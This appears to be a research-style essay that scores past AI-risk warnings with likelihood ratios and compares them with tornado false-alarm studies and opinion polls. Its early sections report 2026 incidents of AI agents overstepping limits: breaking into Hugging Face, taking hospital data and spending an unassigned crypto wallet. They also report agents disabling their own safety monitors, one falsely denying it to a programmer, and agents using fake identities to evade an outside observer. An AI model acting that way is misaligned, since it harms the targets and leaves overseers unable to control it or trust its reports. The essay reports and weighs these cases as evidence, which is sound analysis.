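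Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees these incidents as an old machine-learning problem. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. The British testers had switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access on purpose, and some of their prompts were faulty. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming, replies that the agents repeatedly chose methods nobody had authorized. In some runs they did so even though they could have completed the task as intended. He also notes that similar behavior has appeared at several developers, all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

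Mitchell is right about why agents attacked things at all, but her explanation is weaker for the runs in which a legitimate route was open. Hobbhahn's point about several developers is a better argument than any number of reports from one developer. If three developers' incidents were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a listener's trust would rise from 50 to 77 percent. The incidents aren't fully independent, because the companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text. The incidents also had different causes. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped together an escape, some accidental connections and a deliberate connection.

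### The disabled monitors

Forlini reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. One agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both had questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June and all come from one company, so they are close to the example of ten reports from one laboratory. There may well be more cases, since OpenAI didn't notice three of the four it added that week until August or September.

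*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase is memorable because it sounds like a film about a robot uprising, but that resemblance also makes imitation of fiction a more likely explanation than it would be for a stolen password.

Two cases disclosed on October 20 come closest to the old warnings about overseers. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether its agents were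 following instructions too zealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

The false denial is the most worrying detail, but AI models also make false statements by mistake, including about their own work. Researchers could compare how often agents that copy code leave out monitors with how often they leave out other parts the program can run without, such as usage statistics. Similar rates would make carelessness the likely cause, while a much higher rate for monitors would make evasion far more plausible. OpenAI has also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, so it may have enough cases to start checking.

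| Incident | Motive | Concealment | Persistence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A better score; some gathering of access for general use | Unauthorized channels, but plans in readable reasoning | Weeks, including after the board was erased | Limited private data taken |
| UK tests | Completing the task | Fake identities and edited activity, aimed at an outsider | Considered a second attempt | None found |
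| Disabled monitors | Unknown | One false denial to a programmer | No sign of it | None reported |

Some of these failures would have been hard to find in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. Bostrom had warned that good results in a sandbox could mislead people, but he described an AI that passes its tests as part of a plan. OpenAI says that its model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

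### The genie that understood

Some of the old predictions did badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a wish-granting machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and may do it by throwing her out. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In 2017 Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. MIRI researchers often said it would be hard to specify what people value.

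Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who called the case for doom unfalsifiable, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 made specifying human values look much easier. It generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Suppose the MIRI view had implied a 70 percent chance that AI this capable would often misread ordinary requests, and the critics had put the chance at 30 percent. GPT-4's good behavior then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, which lowers a listener's trust in the MIRI view from 50 to 30 percent.

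MIRI's researchers reply that they always expected a very intelligent AI to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett accepts that they said this, but quotes them to show that they also expected trouble with specifying values. He seems to be right about what they said. One of the researchers has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to get so good at language so early.

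The incidents of 2026 help MIRI's case more than Barnett's essay suggests. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face correctly wrote that its instructions were to exploit the test target, not an outside company. It paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". The agents that took the hospital data and the cryptocurrency also raised the right objection before ignoring it. Barnett himself reads the old MIRI essays as warning about an AI that pursues the objective it was given and is indifferent to what people intended. That is a fairly good description of an agent that hacks a company to satisfy a grading program.

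AI agents also still misread instructions. One treated a ban on chat messages as permission to silence security alerts, much like Mickey's broom in *Fantasia*, which kept fetching water after the room had flooded.

### Scoring the old claims

The ratios below are rough judgments. They compare each claim with the view of a well-informed sceptic who expected AI agents to be over-eager and to exploit flawed scoring.

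| Claim | Ratio | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI will game its objective | 1.1 | Behavior confirmed many times; large-scale harm still open |
| AI will gather access and resources that help with almost any goal | 2 | Partly confirmed, mainly by Hugging Face |
| AI will deceive its overseers | 1.5 | Partly confirmed, on thin evidence |
| AI will resist being shut down and copy itself | About 1 | Open; laboratory hints only |
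| AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win | None yet | Open |
| AI will misread what people want | 0.4 | Mostly wrong for ordinary requests |

The theorists were most clearly right in predicting that AI systems would game their objectives, but they deserve almost no extra credit for this compared with this sceptic. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, notes that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in nearly any objective they write. The theorists deserve much more credit compared with people who dismissed the problem. The prediction that AI systems would gather resources has a higher ratio, although the evidence for it is weaker, because fewer people expected it.

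The treacherous turn is the hardest warning to score. If the AI of 2026 were already hiding its intentions until it could win, clumsy break-ins with the plans written out in full would be surprising. If such break-ins had a probability of 0.2 under that theory and 0.6 under its rivals, seeing them would lower a listener's confidence in the theory from 50 to 25 percent. But Bostrom was writing about later and much stronger systems, so his claim remains unresolved. Good behavior can't resolve it either, because a treacherous AI and a safe one would both behave well.

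Resistance to shutdown is easier to test. Researchers could give agents an ordinary task with no pressure to finish it, let them complete it, and then switch them off. If an agent interfered with the shutdown, it would be hard to blame over-eagerness to finish the task. That result in agents from several developers would be far stronger evidence for the theorists' case than another twenty instances of cheating on a test.

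## Running the whole record through the models

The same record of AI warnings can leave a listener with almost no trust or almost complete trust in the people who gave them, depending on how she scores it. A listener who starts with 50 percent trust ends with 0.05 percent if she works from headlines, 11 percent if she works from the original wording, and 96 percent if she also gives credit for partial confirmation.

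### The entries

In the two-type model, a well-informed sceptic's probabilities can stand in for the alarmist's, because an alarmist's warnings should come true only as often as such a sceptic would expect. All the likelihood ratios in the table are assumptions. Entries marked P are partial confirmations.

| Entry | Assumed ratio and reason | Odds | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: no known major harm from the model itself | 0.98: the delay implied a risk of only about 2% | 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 | 49% |
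| GPT-2: later models mass-produced spam and propaganda | 1.3: likely on either view, and years late | 0.98 × 1.3 = 1.27 | 56% |
| Pause letter: agents escaped containment in 2026 (P) | 1.5: sceptics also expected over-eager agents | 1.27 × 1.5 = 1.91 | 66% |
| Biology: models know the subject (P) | 1.8: 90% against 50% | 1.91 × 1.8 = 3.44 | 77% |
| Biology: beginners do better on paper (P) | 2.7: 80% against 30% | 3.44 × 2.7 = 9.29 | 90% |
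| Biology: no clear gain in the laboratory | 0.67: the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds | 9.29 × 0.67 = 6.22 | 86% |
| Biology: no known attack by July 2026 | 0.98: safeguards may have prevented one | 6.22 × 0.98 = 6.10 | 86% |
| Timelines: two years without AGI | 0.74: for a forecaster who gave it an even chance within four years | 6.10 × 0.74 = 4.51 | 82% |
| Timelines: coding scores well below *AI 2027* in mid-2025 | 0.5: a slow start is half as likely on a fast path | 4.51 × 0.5 = 2.26 | 69% |
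| Timelines: AI does 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard (P) | 8: 40% against 5% | 2.26 × 8 = 18.05 | 95% |
| Misalignment: AI games its objectives (P) | 1.1: most developers expected it | 18.05 × 1.1 = 19.86 | 95% |
| Misalignment: AI gathers access it doesn't need for its task (P) | 2: few sceptics expected it | 19.86 × 2 = 39.71 | 98% |
| Misalignment: AI deceives its overseers (P) | 1.5: thin evidence | 39.71 × 1.5 = 59.57 | 98% |
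| Misalignment: AI misreads what people want | 0.4: mostly wrong for ordinary requests | 59.57 × 0.4 = 23.83 | 96% |

The calculation rounds the odds at each step. It leaves out warnings that are still open, such as Amodei's about a botnet, which have a ratio of 1. It also leaves out Kokotajlo's 2021 story, since people still discuss it partly because it did well.

The ratio for spam is low because the misuse came late. Clark (2024) adds in *Import AI 375* that the misuse mattered less than he had expected, and that OpenAI's list left out what was probably the most disruptive use of language models, mass-producing low-grade text for money.

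The laboratory ratio comes from Hong and colleagues, whose trial had a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues adjusted their estimates by about as much when they learned the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell by a third, which implies a ratio of 0.67. The estimate from the 15 who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent, which implies a ratio of 0.56.

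Some biologists would put the ratio closer to 1. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. With a ratio of 1, the biology entries alone would raise trust from 50 to 83 percent. They would raise it to 57 percent with a ratio of 0.28, which is right for someone who had expected AI to triple the odds.

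### Three ways to code the record

A headline coder counts five warnings (GPT-2, the pause letter, biological weapons, AGI and rogue AI) and no catastrophes. She reads all five as bold, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Her trust falls from 50 percent to 18, 5, 1, 0.2 and then 0.05 percent.

Headlines and summaries also shorten deadlines. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei's two to three years became "as little as two years". A coder working from that phrase would mark the warning as failed in July 2025, a year early. Portside reported one researcher's figure of over 10 percent as the chance of human extinction by 2030. If the researcher was Hubinger, whose forecast covered a decade, Portside cut about six years from his deadline.

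The headline coder is wrong to count every absent catastrophe as a failure and to treat every warning as a confident prediction. If she made only the first mistake and used the cautious rates of 10 and 1 percent, five failures would lower her trust only to 38 percent. Most of her loss of trust therefore comes from exaggerating how sure the sources were.

A coder who uses the original wording and leaves out the partial confirmations has seven entries:

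0.98 × 1.3 × 0.67 × 0.98 × 0.74 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Her trust is 11 percent. This method is unfair to the sources, despite looking rigorous. She has left out the early-stage tests that went well for them but kept two that went badly, the laboratory trial and the coding scores. If she leaves out those two as well, her trust is 27 percent.

Adding the partial confirmations gives the 96 percent in the table. That figure is too high because several of those entries record the same event or trend.

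### The counting model

The counting model's percentages are hit rates, so they can't be compared directly with levels of trust. The model counts only hits and failures. Spam is the one clear hit, and the failures are the laboratory trial, the coding scores and the misreading of requests. The precaution over GPT-2, the missing attack and the two years without AGI are neither, so the model excludes them. The seven partial confirmations count as hits only in the last row.

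| Coding | Hits | Failures | Hit rate from Beta(2,18) | Hit rate from Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0 | 5 | 8% | 14% |
| Original wording | 1 | 3 | 13% | 33% |
| With partial confirmation | 8 | 3 | 32% | 69% |

The order of the codings is the same as in the two-type model, but the range is much narrower. Counting also gives every result the same weight, however surprising it was. The finding that an AI games its objectives, which nearly everybody expected, adds as much to the hit rate as the freelance result, which few sceptics expected.

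### Entries that share a source or a cause

People seem to understand that agreement is worth less when sources have something in common. Three economists who predict a crash are much less persuasive if they all work for the same company than if they reached their predictions independently. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), participants heard several sources make the same unlikely claim. Their trust in the sources fell after the first report, rose as others agreed, and fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background.

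Errors in AI forecasts can also be correlated. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told senators that recent advances had led him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human level. The three shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning and were responding to the same progress. If their new estimates prove wrong, a coder should count the three errors as little more than one failure.

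One person's repeated forecasts can also be wrong for the same reason. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond*, Elon Musk has said every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars were roughly a year from driving themselves. Each forecast had its own deadline, so he has seven entries in the coding sheet. But if he misjudged the problem in the first year, he was likely to misjudge it in the second, so his seven failures are weaker evidence about his reliability than seven unrelated failures would be.

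A simple correction is to group the entries and keep only the one furthest from 1 in each group.

| What the entries share | Ratios | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-2 announcement | 0.98, 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Models became more capable than sceptics expected | 1.8, 2.7, 8 | 8 |
| Physical biology is hard | 0.67, 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Progress towards AGI was slower than the boldest forecasts | 0.74, 0.5 | 0.5 |
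| The Hugging Face break-in | 1.5, 1.1, 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1.5, 0.4 | Both |

The remaining ratios multiply to 4.2, which lowers trust from 96 to 81 percent. This correction probably goes too far, since beginners' results in biology add some evidence to the freelance result. A fair figure for these ratios is between 81 and 96 percent.

### Which assumption matters most

| Coding | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
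|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, read as bold | Under 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Headlines, read as cautious | 6% | 38% | 71% |
| Original wording | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| With partial confirmation | 73% | 96% | 99% |
| With partial confirmation, grouped | 32% | 81% | 94% |
| Grouped, without the freelance result | 14% | 59% | 85% |

In the last row, the beginners' results on paper take the place of the freelance result in its group.

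Reading the headlines as cautious instead of bold changes the final odds most, multiplying them by about 1,150. Crediting partial confirmation multiplies them by about 190, and raising the starting probability from 10 to 80 percent multiplies them by 36. Dropping the freelance result, the strongest entry, divides the ungrouped odds by eight, and grouping the entries divides them by about six.

So two people who disagree about those who warn about AI could settle much of their argument by looking up what the warnings said. They would find it harder to agree on how much a partly confirmed warning should count. A reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* commented on a test in which teams had to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. The reader wrote that if the teams had merely searched the model's training documents for malicious instructions, the result would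 be a reason to think less of AI safety research. The reader then learned that some teams had used a cleverer method, but still found the test artificial. For this reader, a result that researchers might call a success could have had a ratio below 1.

### A separate score for each hazard

In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a LessWrong essay on the fable, Grace calls for "rich track records" of the predictions made by "a person or a movement". Records of people work better, because a single score for "AI warners" raises trust in one source's warning when a different source was right about something else. The freelance result supports forecasters who expected fast progress, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a beginner can grow a virus, so a listener who trusts the next biological warning at 96 percent is relying partly on evidence about office work.

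Combining warnings about different hazards makes more sense when they come from one person. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and also gave the biological warning, so a listener could reasonably use both to judge him.

The scores by hazard are much less extreme. The table groups the pause letter with misalignment because both concern AI that people can't control, and it counts the Hugging Face break-in only once. Each score starts from 50 percent. The table also gives the number of further quiet years that would bring each score below 20 percent.

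| Hazard | With partial confirmation | Quiet years | Original wording | Quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written spam and propaganda | 56% | Not applicable | 56% | Not applicable |
| Biological weapons | 76% | 211 | 40% | 80 |
| AGI arriving soon | 75% | 17 | 27% | 3 |
| Loss of control | 55% | 149 | 29% | 45 |

Quiet years no longer matter for spam because it has already arrived. For AGI, a quiet year is one in which AGI doesn't arrive and nothing else changes the odds. The yearly ratio is 0.86, from the same constant-rate forecast as before.

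The biology figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A quiet year, meaning one without such an epidemic, therefore has a ratio of 0.985/0.997, or 0.988. Seven independent repeats of the laboratory trial with the same result would lower a warning's score as much as two centuries of quiet years.

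For loss of control, the yearly ratio is based on the source putting the risk at 10 percent per decade and the sceptic putting it at zero. A source as alarmed as Christiano would lose the listener's trust much faster. If his "high risk" within three years means 20 percent, and the sceptic says 1 percent, the score falls below 20 percent after 23 years. If he means 50 percent, that takes seven years. These figures apply only if the source renews the warning each time it expires. If the source never renews it, the warning can lower trust only once, however long the listener waits.

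### Using different numbers

Anyone who disagrees with a ratio can replace it without redoing the whole table:

1. Write down how likely the result was if the source is reliable, then how likely a well-informed sceptic would have thought it.
2. Divide the first number by the second to get the new ratio.
3. Multiply the final odds by the new ratio and divide by the old one.
4. Divide the new odds by one plus the new odds to get the level of trust.

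For example, a reader may think a sceptic should have given the freelance result a 20 percent chance instead of 5. The ratio is then 0.4/0.2, or 2, instead of 8. This change alone lowers the timeline odds from 2.96 to 0.74 and trust in the short timelines from 75 to 43 percent, so the AGI record now counts against its forecasters.

It is easy to cheat by choosing ratios after seeing the results. *How I hope the EA community will respond* warns that forecasters can find "a million ways" to have been right, for example by saying that safety measures held AI back. One check is to calculate the ratio for the opposite result. With the table's original figures for the freelance result, a lower score would have had a ratio of 0.6/0.95, or 0.63. Anyone who would not have applied that ratio to a lower score isn't justified in applying the ratio of 8 to the actual score.

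## What false alarms cost in weather warnings and laboratory games

The credibility models calculate how much trust a consistent listener should lose when a warning fails. Real people may lose more than that, or hardly notice the failure. The best measurements come from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, and from experiments in which people decide whether to follow imperfect advice.

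### Tornado warnings

A tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. This result is especially worrying because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ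 in ways their analysis did not account for.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done in response to a tornado or tornado warning. They completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, all within about a month of one of 17 such events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. Trainor and colleagues estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

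The people interviewed did not seem to know that false alarms were common. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most of the counties more than half of the warnings were false alarms. The actual share of false alarms did not predict a person's rating once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the rating did not predict whether the person acted. The researchers urged caution about the result because only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and women and older people were overrepresented.

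Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people online in twelve southeastern states and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. On average, respondents thought 39 percent of their local warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure in their counties was about 87 percent. The actual figure did not predict respondents' estimates or whether they said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. An earlier survey of 640 students, described by Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) in *Socio-meteorology*, had found the opposite.

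Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react after a false alarm. Fifty-eight percent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 44 percent said they would be more critical of it, so some must have expected to do both.

### Salting the roads

In an experiment, researchers can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

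Most of the students got advice from a computer aid. The researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt, which changed how often its advice was a false alarm. The table uses the fuller results from 354 students in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. A compliance score of 1 means the advice made no difference, because students without it made the same choices just as often.

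| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it caught, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 16 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 12 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 7 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The highest rate of false alarms reduced both trust and compliance. But among students who received only advice, cutting the rate from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. The students said they most trusted the version of the aid that gave the fewest warnings, but it had no influence on their choices, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

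Telling students the probability of freezing helped much more. With the aid set at the correct 20 percent, the average expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920, so telling students the probability removed almost half of the avoidable loss. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

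### Probabilities and bare recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the same idea in a game unrelated to weather. In each of 100 rounds, players chose whether to pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In the version most like a disaster warning, protection cost 75 tokens and the risk averaged 50 percent, so a player with no forecast did best by taking the risk. The forecasts were valuable because they identified the rounds in which it was better to pay because the risk was above 75 percent.

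Each group of 30 players received a different kind of forecast. The table shows how often they made the better choice.

| Forecast | When it was better to take the risk | When it was better to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Recommendation only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

A recommendation without a probability worked well when it told people to do what they would have done anyway, but much less well when it told them to pay for protection. Bolton and Katok trace this to the cry-wolf effect. They counted a forecast as an error if the choice it favored turned out to be wrong. Players who had seen more errors were less willing to depart from their usual choice when a forecast called for it. After allowing for practice, each earlier error lowered the odds of following such a forecast by about 9 percent if players saw only a recommendation, and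 by about 5 percent if they saw the probability.

This makes sense because a recommendation to pay looks wrong whenever the loss doesn't happen, while someone told the risk is 80 percent should expect no loss one time in five. In a second study with 118 players, Bolton and Katok told some of them how the recommendation was calculated from the risk. The explanation made no significant difference, but showing the actual probability did.

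### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Deaths depend on what everyone in a tornado's path did, as well as on their housing and luck. Interviews and surveys measure what people say they did or think they would do next time. Laboratory games record real choices, but the players risk only a few dollars and know a forecast is coming every round.

Memory probably explains part of the conflict between the two large surveys, because Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of older ones. Lim's respondents also lived in counties that had received only about 13 tornado warnings each in five years. With so few warnings, luck alone would typically move a county's false alarm ratio by about nine percentage points, which would make a real effect harder to find. Still, Lim's estimates, taken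 at face value, are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as Trainor's main estimate, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

People are poor judges of how many false alarms they have had. Sirens and broadcasts announce a tornado warning, but Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public afterwards that it was false. People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. Of the people they interviewed, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. A further 7 percent described a siren test or a malfunction. Most of the interviews followed a real tornado, which may have made people less likely to recall earlier false alarms.

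Many false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but other things seem to matter more. In both surveys, false-alarm ratios and personal circumstances together explained less than a fifth of the variation in who took action.

This helps explain why the public still trusts the Weather Service's warnings when three in four are false. Lim's respondents thought about 65 percent of tornado alerts were accurate. Only 459 cited doubts about an alert's accuracy as a reason for not acting, compared with 1,341 who had not thought the storm was a threat.

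Sheltering also takes each person little time, so under the cost-loss rule it can be worthwhile even if most warnings are false alarms, but the total time across the country is considerable. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion, though many ignored the warnings and lost no time. In 2007 the Weather Service began warning only the area threatened by a storm instead of whole counties, a change expected to save more than 160 million of those hours. Reducing false alarms can therefore be worthwhile even if they don't make anyone trust warnings less.

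### From tornadoes to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent, local and issued by one agency. Each expires, usually in less than an hour, and anyone can then check whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI come from many rival sources, concern the whole world and often have no deadline. People also have no shelter to go to after an AI warning. Most can respond only by supporting a policy or changing how they use AI, so a study of sheltering from tornadoes is little help in predicting what they will do.

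We therefore can't use the figure of 12 to 29 percent more deaths to estimate the harm done by a failed AI warning. The public's tolerance of tornado warnings also doesn't show that it would put up with three false AI alarms in four. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and people see the wreckage on the news, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Some of the precautions that people warning about AI want, such as a long pause, are also far more burdensome than an hour in a shelter.

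A siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, may be a closer comparison. It is meant to warn residents if an upstream dam fails, which has never happened. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) reports that the siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. During the first false alarm, in 2020, cars jammed the roads out of town. The mayor says that now, when he drives to the evacuation site after an alarm, nobody joins him. Lim told the magazine that the way people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure.

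Sawada and colleagues simulated floods in a town where people's readiness depends equally on their memory of past floods and their trust in warnings. Trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. Lost trust does more damage when floods are rare, because people have fewer floods to remember and forecasters get fewer chances to win trust back. The researchers assumed that false alarms reduce trust, so the simulation can't show that they do. But if they do, they should undermine warnings about AI more than warnings about tornadoes.

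Carnation is only one town, and its false alarms came from faulty equipment and human error. Its residents learned that the siren was unreliable, not that experts had misjudged a danger. But the director of the senior center says the false alarms have left the center better prepared to evacuate.

The finding about memory probably applies to AI too, and may be stronger there. If people can't say how often their local tornado warnings fail, they are unlikely to know how many AI warnings have failed. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the true ratio. Someone who says that AI researchers are always wrong may likewise be expressing dislike of them. The tendency to define a false alarm by blame should also apply to AI, since critics of AI warnings often complain of hype or bad faith as well as error.

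The most useful finding for people who warn about AI is that stating probabilities helps. A policymaker can weigh "a 10 percent chance within ten years" against the cost of acting, and has less reason to feel deceived if nothing happens. But the benefit would probably be smaller than in the laboratory, where the probabilities were sound and players soon learned how each round turned out. Nobody can yet check whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is the right figure. People also sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk at all, as LeClerc notes.

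In the salting experiment, students said they trusted the advice that influenced them least. So a survey could find that people no longer trust those who warn about AI but still act on the warnings, or that they still trust them but do nothing. None of these studies can show whether one group's failed AI warnings also damage trust in other groups that give them, because tornado warnings come from a single agency.

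## How many unfulfilled AI warnings audiences have tolerated

Polls, legislation and share prices since 2023 give some direct evidence of how people respond to failed AI warnings, which weather research can't provide. The models predict that public trust would have collapsed by late 2026 if people scored the warnings as the headline coder does, fallen modestly if they interpreted the same headlines as cautious claims, and risen if they also gave credit for partial confirmation.

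### Five audiences

Fatigue would look different in each audience, so it makes sense to decide what to measure before looking at the results.

| Audience | Indicator | Sign of fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Answers to poll questions whose wording stays the same | Concern falls while nothing happens |
| Legislators | Statements and bills after a warning | Each new warning gets a weaker response |
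| Journalists | How they use old warnings when covering a new one | They cite the old ones as reasons to ignore it |
| AI and security researchers | Whether they endorse a warning or change their work | Silence or ridicule |
| Investors | Share prices and spending plans | Warnings stop moving prices |

The indicator for investors is nearly useless, because warnings don't seem to have scared them. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delays. In March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Investors can believe a warning and still expect to make money, especially when a company warns that its model is capable enough to be dangerous.

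### Did public concern fall?

In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent in a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November. It was 36 percent around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and 37 percent the following March. By June 2025 it was back to 43 percent (YouGov, 2025).

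The ten-point fall happened over 20 months without an AI catastrophe, as you would expect if people were tiring of the warnings. At about the time of the lowest reading, Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions, and he may have been right. But concern then rose by seven points in seven months, also without a catastrophe, and trust lost through failed warnings shouldn't return without any successes.

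The fall was also much bigger than it would be if people updated their trust consistently. If a source puts the risk at 10 percent per decade, 20 months without the predicted event should lower trust in that source only from 50 to 49.6 percent. People were probably forgetting about the subject rather than tracking whether the warnings came true. Some of the fall may also come from changes in the surveys, since the first had only three questions and the later ones had many more.

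Other pollsters have repeated broader questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the share who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks about harm in people's own daily lives, and YouGov (2026) asks about effects on society.

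| Negative answers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: negative for society | – | – | 34% (December) | 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

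Gallup's series dips and recovers like YouGov's extinction series, but Pew's has hardly moved in three years. Both series end within a point of their 2023 level. Pew's big rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In Britain, too, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023, after YouGov (2023) had tracked it for six years. ChatGPT and the best-known warnings arrived within months of each other, so these polls can't show which alarmed people.

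None of this looks like the collapse in trust that the headline coder's scoring would produce. But the polls can't rule out a smaller loss, because concern might have risen much further if some of the warnings had come true.

Support for regulation is harder to track because no pollster seems to have published an identically worded question covering 2023 to late 2026. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 48 percent wanted much more regulation of AI and 27 percent wanted somewhat more. The closest thing to a long series is a Fox News question about whether the federal government can regulate AI properly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39 percent were confident it could in 2023 and 36 percent in 2026. That question measures confidence in the government, and people can lack that confidence but still want regulation.

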